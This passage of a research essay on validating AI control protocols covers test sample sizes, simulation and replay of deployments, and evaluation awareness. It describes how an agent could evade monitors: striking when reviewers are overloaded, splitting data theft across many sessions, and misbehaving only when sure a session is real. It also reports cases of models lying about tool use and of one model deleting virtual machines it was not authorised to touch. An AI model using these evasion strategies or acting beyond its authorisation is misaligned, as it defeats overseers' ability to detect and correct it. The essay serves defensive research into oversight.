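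Kaur argues more generally that, without further assumptions, a clean test limits the failure rate only for the mix of cases in the test. All the failures could lie among cases that the test almost never includes and the agent almost always picks. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 ordinary user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur admits that this is weak evidence about adversaries, because ordinary queries are not attacks and nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks.

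The remedy is to test each family separately, which takes more attempts. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5% in every one of ten families, the company needs 59 clean attempts in each, or 590 in total. For a claim of 1%, it needs 2,990. Running ten tests doesn't increase the number of attempts needed per family, because the protocol passes only if all ten are clean. If any family has a miss rate of 5% or more, the protocol will fail that family's test at least 95% of the time.

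A test this strict also fails good protocols. A protocol with a miss rate of only 0.5% in every family would catch all 590 attempts, and so pass, only about 5% of the time. If the company runs 124 attempts per family and allows up to two misses in each, the same protocol passes about 78% of the time, but the test requires 1,240 attempts.

Attempts run quickly when only software is involved. Human reviewers are slower, and a test of them has to keep the usual proportion of false alarms, or they will soon learn that the alarms are real. In the earlier example with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, 9 of the 1,009 alarms were true. At that ratio, a test with 59 flagged attempts would need about 6,600 alarms in total, which would take more than six months to review for one family. The company could reasonably test the monitor on every family and the reviewers on only a few, as long as it makes clear in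 its security claim which figures include the reviewers.

However many attempts the company runs, the result covers only the families that its testers thought of.

### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Some harms are so severe that a company would want a failure rate far below 1 in 100. Engineers who build flight-control software have worked with such requirements for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

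Testing can't confirm that software meets a requirement for an extremely low failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years.

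Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. If an observer starts with no information and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. The observer therefore needs to see a billion hours without failure to expect a billion more with even odds. The same rule holds approximately for simulated attempts, so a protocol that has caught 1,000 in a row has about an even chance of catching the next 1,000.

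An observer with a strong prior belief can make do with less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. That person must already believe the odds are nearly even before the test begins. They also consider a company whose development method has always succeeded. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who began with no information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For that observer, ten good protocols in a row would leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is bad.

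AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can simulate many attempts at once and real attempts may be rare. Butler and Finelli found that the waiting time shrinks if the tester can run cases much faster than they occur in real use. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait falls to 16 days. They set this aside because flight software receives about ten inputs a second. But an AI company could simulate 30,000 attempts in a few days and see none in a year of live use. Making the simulated attempts realistic and different from one another is harder than running them.

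Designers often try to reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If each of two monitors misses 1% of attempts, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attempt only 0.01% of the time. Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for aircraft systems in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. They argue that testing cannot establish this independence, because the tester would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and that rate is too low to measure.

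Experiments provide evidence against the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when the teams writing the versions never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails the others are more likely to fail too. There is at least as much reason to expect two monitors built on similar AI models to miss the same attack. The company should probably use both monitors, but it needs about 30,000 attempts against the pair with no misses before it claims a joint miss rate of 0.01%.

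Self-driving cars show how much live use it can take to support a claim about rare failures. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the zero-failure test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

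Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not supply the evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale. Ten years later, customers' trips have made the necessary distances achievable. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The zero-failure figure applies only if no one dies over those miles, but the company can now measure less extreme outcomes well. Over about the same distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, describes an outside study in which researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 25%.

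Small counts are weak evidence, even when they come from real deployments. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. Human drivers who average 1.2 such crashes over that distance would still have none about 30% of the time.

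People notice serious car crashes, so each mile driven without one counts as a successful trial. The company can't count its 200,000 monthly sessions this way, because almost none of them test the protocol and a successful theft may go unnoticed.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach considers only a car's mileage, even though developers take many precautions that justify some confidence before the first drive. It would be better to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, and it also applies to control protocols, whose designers know something about how the safeguards work. But Littlewood and Strigini's example shows how much of the final number may then come from the designers' initial confidence, so they should publish that confidence and their reasons for it.

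### What stratified and importance sampling can add

Testers can learn more from a fixed number of trials by using stratified sampling, in which they divide the possible attempts into groups and decide how many to draw from each. The monitor described earlier catches 99% of attempts in ordinary coding but only 60% in database maintenance, which makes up 5% of sessions. If the company drew 59 attempts at random from all sessions, about three would fall in maintenance, and the monitor would catch all 59 about 17% of the time. If the company set aside just ten attempts for maintenance, the monitor would catch all ten less than 1% of the time.

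With importance sampling, the tester draws most of the trials from the conditions where failures seem most likely, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of attempts come when the reviewers are overloaded, and that the protocol misses 10% of those and none of the others. Its average miss rate is then 0.1%. With random sampling, the tester would need almost 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Simulating only overloaded hours reduces that to 29. With 1,000 such attempts, the tester would see about 100 misses and could estimate the average miss rate as 0.1%, give or take 0.02 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to produce that many misses.

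The reduction in trials depends on the assumption that the protocol never misses outside overloaded hours. If it actually misses 0.1% of attempts in quiet hours, the true average is about twice the estimate, and a test confined to overloaded hours would never reveal it. To rule this out at 95% confidence, the company would have to run almost 3,000 attempts in quiet hours without a miss, which is the testing it was trying to avoid. Importance sampling is therefore much better at measuring a weakness that the testers already suspect than at showing that there are no others.

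It is also hard to decide how much weight to give the success rates for busy and normal periods. For random faults, the company could weight them by how often its reviewers are overloaded. But those records can't supply the weights for an agent that chooses when to act. If the agent can tell when reviewers are busy, it may make all its attempts then and have a 10% chance of success, so the company should use 10% in its security claim.

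## Building a simulated test and checking it against real use

The calculations so far assume that a simulated attempt is a fair substitute for a real one. If the simulation differs from real use in an important way, 3,000 clean trials will give a precise estimate of the protocol's security in the simulation, but not in real use. The likely differences depend on how the testers built the simulation.

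### Three ways to build the test

In a hand-written scenario, a tester makes up a situation and sees how the protocol handles it. The company's tester might write a log in which an agent emails customer records to an outside address, then run the monitor on it. The tester knows exactly what the log contains and can change one detail at a time, such as the size of the file. But each scenario takes time to write, and the set covers only the thefts its writers thought of.

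A synthetic working environment is an imitation workplace where an agent can act on invented files, email accounts and servers. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, also tells it to steal records, and watches what it tries. The agent may find a route the tester didn't plan, such as a forgotten backup account. However, it can find only routes that exist in the imitation, and a company's real systems will have many more.

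In replay, the tester takes a stored session from real use, cuts it off partway and lets the agent continue from there, with or without an instruction to do harm. The starting points include half-finished work, unclear requests and broken tools that few testers would think to invent. The tester has less control over the starting points, because they are limited to what the records contain.

| | Realism | Control | Cost | Coverage |
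|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scenarios | Often low, and easy to recognise as a test | High | Little computing, but a person writes each one | Harms and attacks that the writers thought of |
| Synthetic environments | Depends on how much of the real system the builders copy | High | High at the start, and the builders must keep it up to date | Any attack the agent can find inside the imitation |
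| Replayed records | High for ordinary work, lower once the agent departs from the record | Lower | One large setup, then mostly computing, plus access to private data | Situations common enough to be in the records |

Replaying more sessions covers more situations but not necessarily more attacks. Suppose one session in 10,000 gives an agent an administrator's password by mistake. A tester who replays 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of including at least one such session, and a tester who replays 30,000 has a 95% chance. But if every agent receives the same instruction to email the records out, all 30,000 replays test the same attack.

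OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly distinguishes common problems, which suit replay, from rare but severe ones, which need purpose-built tests. OpenAI still uses both. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests and adversarial auditing alongside deployment simulation, OpenAI's name for replay, and OpenAI judged its GPT-6 Astra model partly on challenging requests from real use and on human red-teaming. The company in the example would also benefit from combining methods. It could use replayed sessions for ordinary work, a synthetic copy of its servers for the attacks, and a few hand-written cases where everyone knows the right answer.

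### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

A tester can check replay by recording its predictions and later comparing them with the model's real replies, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT. They picked starting points at random from recent conversations and used an automated audit to search the new model's replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the AI grader's instructions in advance for each kind they wanted to track, so that the forecast and the later check measured the same thing.

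The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 other behaviours, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The researchers left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

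The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they registered a second set using an improved simulation. They did this on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them. For earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

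The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%), little better than chance. When smaller changes were included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors on the larger changes concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt. A test that every model passes can't show which model is better, and a set of simulated thefts that every monitor catches would likewise fail to show which monitor is better.

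Replay did less well against a much cheaper rival, the forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4 it came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but overall it was no more accurate. It won in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Two categories show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast from replay | Real rate |
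|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay revealed a large rise in lying about tools that a forecast of no change would have missed. But replay was less accurate than that forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay was wrong by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 3.

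The written record also made it harder for the researchers to hide their own mistakes. After seeing the results, they found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured replay. Correcting them removed replay's slight, statistically insignificant lead over the no-change forecast.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. If the company's forecasts were equally good and it expected 1,000 false alarms a month, the real number would fall between about 670 and 1,500 half the time. The company would therefore need enough reviewers to read more than 1,000 alarms a month.

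The audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour has a shorter track record. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Separating errors in the environment from changes in traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation treats the model differently from the live system, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. The traffic was now right, so any remaining gap between the simulated rate and the real one had to come from the environment. The total error is then a product of two factors:

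real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate from replaying new traffic) × (rate from replaying new traffic / forecast)

Suppose the company replays old sessions and forecasts 400 false alarms a month, but gets 1,000. Replaying the new sessions gives 500. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of 2 and the change in traffic for a factor of 1.25, so the company should repair the environment first. The two errors can also partly cancel, so one accurate forecast does not prove that both parts of the simulation are sound.

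The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, none of OpenAI's forecasts would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves users, which they have since fixed.

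Changes in traffic mattered less but were not trivial. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better starting points than conversations from the wide range of dates they used, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions make the comparison uncertain.

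A company can apply this method without waiting for a new model by replaying its current model on that model's own past sessions. If the simulation cannot reproduce what the model did in those sessions, there is little reason to trust its predictions about future use.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation before it, but an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files, servers and websites outside the conversation. It may be impossible to recreate all of these exactly, and giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

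Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, chosen from those for which they had a full copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator could read the original session, run commands on that copy of the code, look up responses from other sessions, and query live services without changing anything. To measure realism, they showed a third model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked the additional resources, and in 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator had them. When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions this way, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

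OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from a simulation of internal traffic. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost. How serious such a mistake is depends on what the machines held, which a transcript alone may not show.

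In a test of a control protocol, the simulated tools' responses have to be correct as well as plausible. Suppose a simulated agent tries to upload customer records, and the model imitating the network returns a success message. The message may look real even if the company's firewall would have blocked the upload, and the test would then count a theft that could not have happened. If the model instead reported a block where the real firewall would have allowed the upload, the test would miss a possible theft. The company should run its actual access rules and monitor inside the simulation, and use the imitating model only for responses that don't determine whether an attack succeeds.

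A replay also has the least recorded material to draw on when it simulates an attack. The researchers note that the original session becomes less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path, and an agent that starts stealing files in the middle of a routine repair has taken such a path. The 49.5% figure applies to ordinary work and doesn't establish that simulated attacks would be equally convincing.

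### What carries over to an agent that intends harm

The study measured ordinary misbehaviour, not resistance to a deliberate adversary. The researchers did not instruct any model to evade a monitor, and they did not test restrictions or human reviewers. They correctly predicted the direction of 92% of large changes, which does not mean that any safeguard would catch 92% of attacks. A sample of typical conversations is much better evidence of a model's habitual misbehaviour than of what an agent would do if it chose when to misbehave.

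The company can still make forecasts that live use can contradict. It can forecast its false alarms, the time reviewers will need and the number of harmless sessions it will delay, then compare each with the next month's records. It should also compare each forecast with the simple assumption that next month will be like this one. These checks cover most of the company's security claim apart from the miss rate. For the miss rate, it could plant harmless imitations of attacks among real records and forecast how many of these seeded cases the protocol will catch.

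A simulation that predicts one quantity accurately may still get another wrong. For example, it might predict the false alarm rate almost perfectly because it replays real harmless sessions, but give a miss rate that is far too low because its simulated thieves are clumsy.

### A simulator that passed every trial

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, studied a much simpler system in which they could check the outcome directly. They ran the same tasks in a smart-home simulator and in a real home, where a camera recorded the lights. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the real light had not yet changed when checked, a fraction of a second after the command. In 20, the home's software still reported the old state. Once the lights had settled, the camera showed no failures.

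The same 240 trials therefore give a failure rate of 17.5%, 8.3% or zero, depending on what the tester checks and when. A light that goes out a quarter of a second late rarely matters, but a delay in a control protocol might. Suppose the company's protocol cancels an agent's access as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. Access ends immediately in the simulation, but in the real system the agent's existing connection stays open for 30 seconds, long enough to copy a file. A tester who checks only at the end of the session will find the access cancelled in both.

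The researchers also checked the camera before each session by confirming that it recorded a clear difference in brightness between a light that was on and one that was off. They threw out early sessions in which dusk or midday light spoiled the contrast. When a measurement was missing, they recorded no verdict for that trial instead of a pass. A company that relies on its network logs could run a similar check by sending a harmless file out of the building and confirming that the transfer appears in the log. Otherwise, an empty log may mean only that the log doesn't record such transfers.

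Zhan and colleagues also compared the first simulator with a second one on 160 of the trials. The two agreed on every trial for which both could produce a result, but they had the same blind spot, which only the camera revealed. If a company builds two simulations on the same assumption about how fast access ends, their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right.

The failures followed a pattern, so the researchers could use earlier measurements to predict them for a different task, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 test sessions, their predictions were better than those of a simpler method that ignored what kind of success was being checked. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a plain table of each device's past delays did better than both. All of this prediction work took place in one home. At two other sites, the researchers found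 no false passes in the trials they could judge, because those systems report a change only after the device has confirmed it. The gap between simulation and reality depends on the system, so each company has to measure its own.

### A procedure for checking a simulation

Engineers have long relied on simulations to make dangerous decisions. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the reforms that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It covers all kinds of simulations, and most of its requirements suit a control protocol well. Together with the lessons of the two studies, these requirements suggest the following steps.

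1. Write down what the simulation is for and how good it has to be. The purpose might be to estimate how often the protocol misses thefts of customer records during coding work, so that managers can decide whether to give agents access to the customer database. The standard of accuracy might be that simulated alarms come within a factor of 1.5 of real ones.

2. Check that the simulation works as its designers intended, which NASA calls verification. A positive control is useful here: turn the monitor off, order the agent to carry out the simplest possible theft, and confirm that the scoring program records a success. If the imitation server rejects every upload, every protocol will look secure.

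3. Check the real-world measurements. NASA wants the data used for comparison to receive as much scrutiny as the simulation itself.

4. Reproduce the present. Replay recent sessions with the current model and compare the alarms, blocked requests, tool failures and reviewing times with what actually happened. Testers may adjust the simulation until it matches, but they then need to try it on sessions that they did not use for the adjustment.

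5. Forecast the effect of the next change, such as a new model, and compare the result with both the live records and the forecast of no change.

6. Vary the settings that nobody is sure about. If doubling the delay before a reviewer opens an alarm raises the miss rate from 8% to 9%, a rough guess at the delay is good enough. If the miss rate jumps to 30%, the company must measure the delay.

7. Record the conditions under which the simulation has matched reality, and decide in advance which changes would make it obsolete. A new monitor or a new tool would usually qualify.

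NASA calls the conditions in the last step the domain of validation. Anyone who uses a simulation outside them must attach a warning and state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the result. Nearly every simulated miss rate for deliberate sabotage would need a warning under this rule, because hardly anyone has real sabotage to compare it with. Managers should see the warning next to the figure, but it is no reason to discard the figure.

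NASA also grades the evidence behind a simulation from 0 to 4, without requiring any particular grade. For validation, level 1 means the design makes sense on paper and fits the available evidence. At level 2 the main results agree with data from a similar system, at level 3 with data from the real system in a representative setting, and at level 4 with data from the real system across its full range of operation. The company's simulation might reach level 3 for false alarms in coding work and only level 1 for sabotage.

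NASA advises against combining the grades for different factors, such as validation and the quality of the input data, because they measure largely independent things. Singh and colleagues do combine evidence, but by a weakest-link rule, so that strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. For a security claim about sabotage, both approaches support publishing the level 1 grade.

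### What a simulation is likely to leave out

Old records contain no sessions with a tool the company will introduce next month. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The company can write synthetic sessions for the new tool, but it has no real sessions to compare them with until agents start using the tool. A sensible compromise is to introduce the tool in a small number of sessions first, review those sessions more closely, and use them as the starting points for replay.

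Public records can be out of date in the same way. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024 to test whether outside auditors could work without a company's private data. The forecasts were useful for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work than for the rest. An outside auditor of a control protocol will therefore need either the company's own sessions or a good synthetic environment.

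Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved in replayed chats. They comparedıthis ranking with one from Petri, a tool that invents its test conversations from scratch. Eleven models appeared in both, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks or because both methods mostly measure common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily. Similarly, a company that finds the same monitor does best in both a replay and a synthetic environment can't be sure that it also does best against rare attacks.

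Long tasks are hard to test by replay because most replays are short. The ChatGPT study regenerated one reply per conversation, and early experiments with several replies brought no clear improvement. The misbehaviour tracked in that study can show up in a single reply, but a theft can be spread over many sessions. An agent could take 10,000 customer records by copying 50 in each of 200 sessions, and each session may look harmless. To test for this, the company must count the whole series as one trial. 3,000 simulated sessions would then give only 15 trials, and even if the protocol caught the agent in all 15, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be 18%.

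A long series of sessions also depends on things no single record includes. Another agent may have left a password in a shared folder two weeks earlier, or a colleague may have switched off a restriction for an afternoon. A simulation that restores the code but not the folder would remove the easiest route to the theft, making the protocol look safer than it is. Testers can look for such gaps by listing everything an agent can read or change in real use and marking what the simulation lacks.

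Attacks that nobody has thought of are the hardest to include, and replaying more conversations helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI says its method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. An attack that an agent would try only under conditions missing from the records will not appear, however many conversations the company replays.

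Testers can use sources other than their own ideas, for example by turning red-team findings into scenarios or, as OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes, by testing monitors on recorded incidents. They can also estimate how much the protocol's performance depends on its monitor having been adjusted on similar attacks. Suppose the company has ten families of theft. It could adjust its monitor using nine of them, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each family has been left out once. If the monitor misses 3% of thefts from the families used to adjust it and 25% from the families left out, 25% is the better estimate of how often it would miss a new kind of theft. Even that may be too optimistic, because the same people wrote all ten families, and a new attack may resemble none of them.

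## Finding out whether a model behaves differently when tested

A company could simulate hundreds of thefts in a faithful copy of its servers and still learn little if the agent realises it is in the copy and changes its behaviour. People use "evaluation awareness" to mean three things: a model's ability to recognise a test when asked, its reasoning about being tested without being asked, and a change in its behaviour because it believes it is being tested. Only the change in behaviour distorts the miss rate, but it is the hardest to measure, so most published figures concern recognition and reasoning.

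### Recognising a test when asked

To measure how well a model recognizes tests, a tester shows it the record of a session and asks whether the record came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. It reports each model's AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors.

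How often a model labels records as tests can depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind records from two benchmarks, it labelled at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same records came from, it labelled more than 89% as tests. Using a question that worked well on one model could also lower another model's score by up to 0.08. A tester who asks every model the same question may therefore rank them wrongly.

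A model may also be recognising only the format of an exam. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for format, the best open model's score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Testers can remove format cues fairly easily, though larger models may notice subtler ones.

The British government's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment. If the task makes a model suspect a test, and real users set the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative. A cue in the environment, such as a file server that looks fake, raises suspicion only in the test. The argument about task cues is less reassuring for tests of control protocols than for ordinary safety tests, because real users almost never tell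 an agent to steal customer records.

### Reasoning about the test without being asked

A tester can measure unprompted reasoning about being tested by having another AI model read the agent's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Researchers call such mentions verbalised or voiced awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also count the broader habit of "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that the task itself does not mention. An agent that leaves a file alone because a monitor might be watching is metagaming, even if it knows that it is in real use. Such an agent may behave well only while it believes that a monitor might be watching.

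Williams and colleagues measured all of this for GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read each complete record and labelled it as a test or real use, and AI monitors searched the reasoning.

| Source of the records | Labelled a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
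| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The copies recognised almost every traditional test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. In many of the real conversations they mistook for tests, users were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.

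How often a model recognises tests when asked is a poor guide to how often it thinks about them unprompted. In a set of about 300 questions about scientific literature, the copies labelled all but one of the records as tests, yet the monitors found no voiced awareness and no reasoning about oversight. In a test of whether the model would sabotage safety evaluations, the monitors found voiced awareness in 43.7% of records and reasoning about oversight in 96.5%. Nearly all of the voiced awareness in the scheming row came from that test, so the 26.8% is not typical of such tests.

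A model may notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% versus 11.0%), but identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5% versus 12.5%). Anyone who measured only voiced awareness would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The news site Forkast reports a similar fall in voiced awareness at OpenAI, from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a matching figure for recognition, we can't tell whether the newer model noticed fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

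Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. But the signal's strength on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every case.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label to check other detection methods against. On one set of questions, the original model mentioned a test in its reasoning 43% of the time. The trained model did so 20% of the time, but put the sign in 99.9% of its answers. The researchers then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal state, and none could reliably predict the sign. For now, a tester can't use a model's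 reasoning or internal state to show that it has failed to notice a test.

### Acting differently because of the test

A tester can measure a change in behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model believes about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how far models' own values bias their answers. When each prompt began with a sentence saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost every model.

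Other researchers intervene in the model's thinking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they inserted the thought that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from Anthropic, where damping one internal signal of awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result.

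However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing the models' remarks about being tested had little or no effect on their answers. Their answers may already have been determined before they mentioned the test.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark called Apollo's scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions anyway. A company therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to its miss rate.

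These results also show why evidence that a model recognises tests does not prove that it behaves differently in them. An agent might recognise 99% of the company's simulated sessions and still attack exactly as it would in real use, in which case the miss rate from the simulation would also apply to real use.

Even a model with a low recognition rate may behave differently in deployment. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* describes a strategy in which a model behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is certain that the situation is real and the action matters. The model doesn't need to recognise any tests to do this. Suppose that one in 10,000 real sessions contains unmistakable evidence that it is real. The agent would then have 20 opportunities to misbehave among the company's 200,000 monthly sessions, and a test that looked like the other 199,980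 wouldn't show how it behaves in those 20.

### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

There is a more general argument that no test can be fully realistic. A company that does not yet trust an agent must test it where it can't do serious harm. To be useful once deployed, the agent must have some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. Testing and deployment therefore always differ, and an agent that can detect the difference can behave well in testing and badly in deployment. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* adds that testers can't directly measure whether an agent detects the difference without deploying it, though they wanted that evidence before deciding whether to deploy.

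The argument proves that a difference exists, but not that any particular agent can see it. An agent learns about its surroundings only through the text and tool results it receives, and a good simulation may supply the same ones. The protocol can also make the difference harder to see. If the company holds every upload for approval, both a real agent and a simulated one will see a message that the upload is waiting. The argument is much stronger for an agent that can act on outside systems and check the results.

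One response is to test on replayed records. The figures of 5.1% for simulated deployment and 5.4% for real use are good evidence that replay removes the cues GPT-5.2 relied on. But the copies of GPT-5.2 had to tell tests from real use in general, and an agent that knows about replay might look for different signs. Li and colleagues found that records keep traces of the model that wrote them, even after another model has rewritten several of the latest messages, so an agent might notice that it did not write the earlier part of its session. The 5.1% also describes ordinary conversations, so it may not apply to a replay in which the tester has added an order to steal data.

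Another approach is to make the test more realistic in steps and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Anthropic made adjustments of this kind when testing ten models with its auditing tool, Petri. Filtering out unrealistic material and rewriting implausible scenarios each reduced signs that the models knew they were being tested. A company could give an agent the chance to copy customer records, without instructing it to, in three versions of the same scenario, with 500 sessions of each. If the agent copies them in 1% of the least realistic sessions, 3% of the more realistic ones and 8% of the most realistic, the rate in real use is probably higher than 8%. If the rate is 1% in all three, the agent may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised all three versions as tests.

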